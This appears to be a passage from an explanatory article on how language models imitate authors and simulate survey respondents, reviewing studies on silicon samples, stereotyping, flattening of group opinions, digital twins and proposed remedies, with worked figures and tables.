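Nguyen and colleagues tested recognition and imitation in the same four models. For recognition, each model judged whether a text was by a given author. For imitation, OpenAI's o3-mini received each model's imitations and judged whether a genuine text was by the same author. The last column averages the results for presidents, Quora users and essay writers when the models also had facts about the author.

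| Model | Correct decisions about authorship | Genuine texts matched to its imitations |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 39% | 82% |

The better a model was at recognising authors, the worse it was at imitating them. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and three of the imitation scores are close together. The ranking also depends on the measure, because GPT-4o-mini did best when the researchers compared imitations with the originals by vocabulary and predictability. But the results show that a model can imitate fairly well without being good at recognising authors, perhaps by repeating phrases from the samples, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

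Nguyen and colleagues also studied disguise, where a model rewrites a text to hide who wrote it. They alternated imitation and disguise for five rounds, using each output as the input to the next step. Imitation partly restored the author's style at first, but less so in later rounds. Disguise is easier because it only has to change enough of the author's habits to break the link with the author. It may also have removed evidence that the next imitation needed.

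Claude Opus 4.7 could name Kelsey Piper from 125 words of an unpublished column. To test whether it can also write in her voice, researchers could give it a summary of an unpublished column and ask for the full text, then ask a colleague of hers to do the same. Her regular readers would see the model's version, the colleague's and her own separately, and say whether she wrote each one. If they accepted the model's version no more often than the colleague's, but accepted her own far more often, the model would have recognised a voice it couldn't reproduce.

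## When does a generated voice misrepresent the people it speaks for?

A generated voice misrepresents people when it gets a writer's attributes wrong, replaces a group's views with a stereotype, makes a group sound more uniform than it is, or gives a real person opinions they don't hold. Each failure takes different evidence to detect, and a method that fixes one can leave the others in place. All four could happen to the student on the ward:

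| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess about the author | the reflection describes being a mother on night shifts, but the student is a father | the student's recorded attributes |
| Stereotype | asked what Polish nurses think about pay, the model writes about homesickness | what Polish nurses say about pay |
| Flattening | asked to answer as 100 different nurses, the model gives one opinion 100 times | how much the nurses' opinions vary |
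| Words or opinions the person doesn't hold | the reflection says the student felt guilty when a patient refused his tablets | the student |

The last failure can occur without the others. The reflection could closely match the student's style and express guilt, which most nurses in that position might well feel, but the student may only have felt annoyed.

### A group that splits 60 to 40

Suppose 60 of the 100 nurses at a hospital favour twelve-hour shifts and 40 oppose them. A researcher prompts a model to answer as each nurse in turn, and it answers "favour" every time. The model has identified the majority view correctly, but its answers put support at 100% instead of 60% and leave out the views of the 40 opponents.

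Checking the answers person by person would hide the problem, because the model is right about 60 of the 100 nurses. On average, a model that answered "favour" at random 60% of the time would get the split right but would be right about only 52 nurses (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Unless a model has information that separates supporters from opponents, it scores highest on individual accuracy by giving everyone the majority answer.

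Flattening also distorts comparisons between groups. If support is 60% at one hospital and 40% at a second, a model that always gives each hospital's majority answer turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If support at the second hospital is 80% instead, the real gap is still 20 points, but the model's answers show no gap.

### Silicon samples

The idea of using language models as survey respondents owes much to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, using details such as race, age, gender, party and ideology. They measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They called the simulated participants a silicon sample.

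People who write online are not representative of voters, so the researchers took the mix of backstories from the survey:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a backstory, P(B) is its share of the survey, and the sum runs over all backstories. This is the same kind of sum as the one over possible authors, except that the researcher sets the weights. Setting the weights can correct for training text with too few churchgoers, but not for a model that wrongly predicts how churchgoers vote.

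| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 matches the person's vote, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| The same, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| The same, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it can't have memorised how people voted in 2020. But the backstories stated each person's party, and strong partisans rarely vote for the other side. For independents, whose affiliation doesn't indicate how they will vote, GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020. Its overall match rate was highest that year, but so was its error in the Republican share of the vote, so accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee accuracy about the population.

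In another test, GPT-3 listed four words that a given person might use to describe Democrats or Republicans. The researchers showed these lists and real people's lists to 2,873 readers, who thought 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the real ones came from humans. The readers guessed the list-writer's party correctly 52.8% of the time for GPT-3 and 60.1% for real people, where chance was 33%. If GPT-3 had been exaggerating partisan differences, readers should have identified the party more often from its lists than from the real ones.

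Argyle and colleagues claimed that a model could reproduce groups' answers, but said this did not mean it could simulate a specific individual.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

A much broader test gave less encouraging results. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's probabilities for the possible answers with the answers of 60 American groups, using the measure

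alignment = average of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

where N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability that would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale. For the nurses, always answering "favour" gives W = 0.4 and an alignment of 0.6. A model that ignored the nurses and split its answers evenly would score 0.9.

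All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the general population than any of the models was. Most models differed from the population about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and did the same for approval of Joe Biden. Its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement among them.

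The researchers then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Even the best of three kinds of prompt for each question brought only a modest improvement, and the models still represented some groups better than others. People aged 65 and over were among the worst represented without such prompts, but *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) points out that the prompting test didn't include age groups.

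A model's answers can align closely with a group's without the model understanding that group. A small base model called ada matched the answers of both liberals and conservatives better than text-davinci-003 did, but unlike the other models, it did not generally improve when prompted to answer as a group. It may have scored well by spreading its answers across the options.

### Caricature

A model writing as a member of a group may write about the group even when it has little to do with the question. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) asked GPT-4 to respond to topics as various kinds of people. When the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 discussed it when writing as "a person", but wrote about identity and activism as "a nonbinary person".

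The researchers define a caricature as a portrayal that is recognisable as a particular group and exaggerates what makes it recognisable. To test for recognisability, they trained a classifier to separate the group's responses from those of an unspecified person. To measure exaggeration, they built an axis in a text embedding that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the group, and calculated

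exaggeration = (s − t) / (g − t)

Here s measures how closely the simulated responses align with the axis, t is the same measure for an unspecified person discussing the topic, and g is the same measure for a member of the group with no topic given. With invented values of s = 0.4, t = 0.1 and g = 0.5, exaggeration is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the response is much closer to a generic portrait of the group than to an ordinary discussion of the topic. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when writing as political groups or marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics.

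All three terms come from the model's own text, so the measure can show that GPT-4 keeps repeating its standard portrayal of a group, but not how much that portrayal differs from real people.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares models' survey answers with those of real people. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. The paper presents this as the opposite of flattening, which it defines as the loss of differences between groups. If flattening instead means a loss of variety within a group, it can occur alongside larger differences between groups, as it did when the gap between the hospitals grew from 20 points to 100.

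*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated people's answers as in real people's. Simulated answers also varied less within each party, with a spread between 41% and 91% of the human level.

### Groups as outsiders see them

A portrayal can also be wrong because it matches what outsiders imagine about a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group, giving 100 responses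 per question.

The researchers used six measures to test whether a model's responses were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They tested four models, which gave 24 comparisons for the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" and 48 for two political questions. The table shows in how many comparisons the model's responses were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

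| Identity | What it is like | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The generated answers for women and members of Generation Z were also closer to the outsiders' version in just over half of the political comparisons. The researchers found no such pattern when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword it more positively, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

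A generated voice can misrepresent people with a disability by making the disability the basis of their political opinions. Responding about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, and that its views came more from sounds and descriptions.

The counts don't show how large the differences were, and the six measures all use the same responses, so the 23 results out of 24 are not independent confirmations. The evidence for flattening is more uniform, with all four models giving less varied answers than members of the group did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted responses into five categories, the 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, while one real participant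 used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated.

### Digital twins

A digital twin simulates one specific person using information about that person instead of a group label. Researchers hoped the extra detail would prevent both stereotypes and flattening.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. To score each twin's answer, the researchers divided its distance from the person's answer by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the score was 0.83.

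| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model, with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model, with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding people's earlier answers to the demographic facts improved the correlation but barely improved accuracy. This can happen when the twins' answers put people in the right order but are too high or too low. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Simulations based only on demographics might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Both sets are off by one point on average, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

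The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.25 from the real person's, 0.18 from those of the model with no personal information, and 0.13 from those of the demographic simulation. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely on demographics. Part of the difference from real people must arise because people answer inconsistently, which no twin could predict, but that can't explain why the twins' answers were so close to the demographic simulation's.

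The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, found targeted online advertising less intrusive, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. A company that consulted twins before introducing a hiring algorithm would therefore underestimate opposition to it. On questions of fact, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people they represented.

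Changing the model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

Digital twins built from a person's own writing can go wrong earlier, by misjudging the writer. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter, whom it made sound much more open than they were. Two smaller models had an average error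 of only 0.47 without reading any posts, because their default answers happened to suit a group whose median score was 4.25.

### When richer information helps

The strongest evidence for twins comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which now uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The table shows how often simulations of these people chose the same answers as they did on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

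| What the answers were based on | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic facts was barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap to people's own consistency.

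Most of the benefit of the interviews came from what people said rather than how they said it. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the speaker's style, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. With just a random fifth of each transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%.

These results look much better than those of Peng and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, yet the interviews still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested twins on new experiments, where earlier answers were less likely to indicate the response. Park and colleagues' simulations had the same difficulty in the economic games, where their average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and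 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Personal information seems to help mainly when it is relevant to the question.

### Why do models misrepresent people?

One proposed cause is that an attribute label gives little information about a person, and the 60.4% figure supports this. Argyle and colleagues got good results because one of their labels, party, nearly determines many people's votes. But a weak label explains only why a model is wrong about individuals. If knowing that someone is a nurse doesn't help much in predicting their view of shifts, the best prediction is the full range of nurses' views, so the model should give varied answers instead of the same one every time.

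Another possible explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that people seldom state their identity when they write, and text that does name a group often comes from outsiders. Their prompt told the model to "speak from the perspective of" a group, and members of a group have little reason to introduce their opinions that way. The explanation also fits the result for White people, who rarely mention their own race. It remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure who had written such text. Text by members of a group can mislead too, since nurses who blog, for example, may think differently from other nurses. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) notes that training data comes from people who write in public, and includes only what they choose to say there.

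Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to pre-training, on the grounds that its loss rewards likely text. That argument doesn't work for a model that samples its answers. Suppose 60% of writers say "favour" and the model gives that word a probability q. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂ (1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.97 bits, when q is 0.6, and rises to 2.67 bits when q is 0.99. Pre-training therefore penalises a model for assigning too little probability to the minority.

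Post-training is a more likely cause, because it rewards the responses that raters prefer rather than a match to how often people give each answer. GPT-3, a base model, did not exaggerate partisanship in the word lists, while text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) also reports that general post-training amplifies flattening. But Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, also post-trained, showed little loss of variety when simulating people from demographic facts. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained without moralising responses flattened groups too, but it was still a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show what pre-training does alone.

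### What the remedies fix

Richer personal data reduces several problems at once. In Park and colleagues' study, adding the interview and survey answers brought the simulations closer to the real participants on most measures:

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
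| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The simulations also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a prediction from the person's demographics, whereas simulations from short self-descriptions had leaned heavily towards the demographic prediction. The remaining errors are large. A researcher who planned an experiment around an effect 4.9 times its real size would recruit far too few people. The extra data also did not make the simulations' choices in economic games less rational.

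*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* found a similar benefit for attitudes to retirement. On all four scales, simulations that used survey answers were more varied than those that used only demographics. Only the simulations with survey answers reproduced how three factors combined to affect people's attitudes.

Using names is a much easier remedy. In 2022, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* used titles and surnames to represent different participants. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", reasoning that names are more often attached to what people write themselves. This often moved the models' portrayals of Black men and women closer to those groups' own answers, though not all the way, and it helped less with White men and women. A name can't indicate that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so this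 remedy does little for two of the groups that the models portrayed worst.

Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, doesn't restore the missing views. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, at which point it wrote nonsense. Its wording was then as varied as people's, but its meaning was still less varied on the other three measures. The mathematics suggests why. Temperature T changes the odds between two answers to

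new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

If a model gives "favour" a probability of 99%, a temperature of 1.4 lowers it only to 96%. Reaching 60% would take a temperature of about 11. Higher temperatures also move the answers to every question towards an even split, so they would make a group that agrees appear divided.

Combining models hasn't matched human variety either, at least on a task where people list words that begin with a given letter. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models, and no model or combination of models was as varied as the human participants. Demographic labels may be unnecessary if a researcher only wants a wide range of ideas and doesn't need them to represent anyone. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from random character descriptions as from demographic labels, and in one model they also did so with star signs and personality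 types.

Researchers can also ask the model for a whole distribution of answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) recommends verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several possible answers with their probabilities. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) scored the distributions that models gave and still found flattening. Another option is to rescale the answers afterwards to match real data. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* did this within each party, which removed the exaggerated gap between parties but left the relationships between a person's different opinions well short of human ones.

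Fine-tuning on real people's answers can reduce distortion further, depending on the training data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It matched people's survey answers 75.2% of the time and closed a median of 69% of the gap on eight measures of distortion. When they fine-tuned it with only demographic facts as input, the figures were 62.2% and 28%. In the economic games, both fine-tuned versions predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* states in its full title that fine-tuning on surveys can erase differences between cultures. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that building demographic information into a model's parameters improved its match to the spread of real answers, but its case study covers only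 two survey questions.

Most of these remedies need answers from the people the model is supposed to represent. Large surveys include few people from small groups or with particular combinations of attributes, and *Necessary for What?* warns that its results may understate how much models flatten these groups. A hospital with 100 nurses could interview some and simulate the rest, but if only two are Polish, it would do better to interview both.
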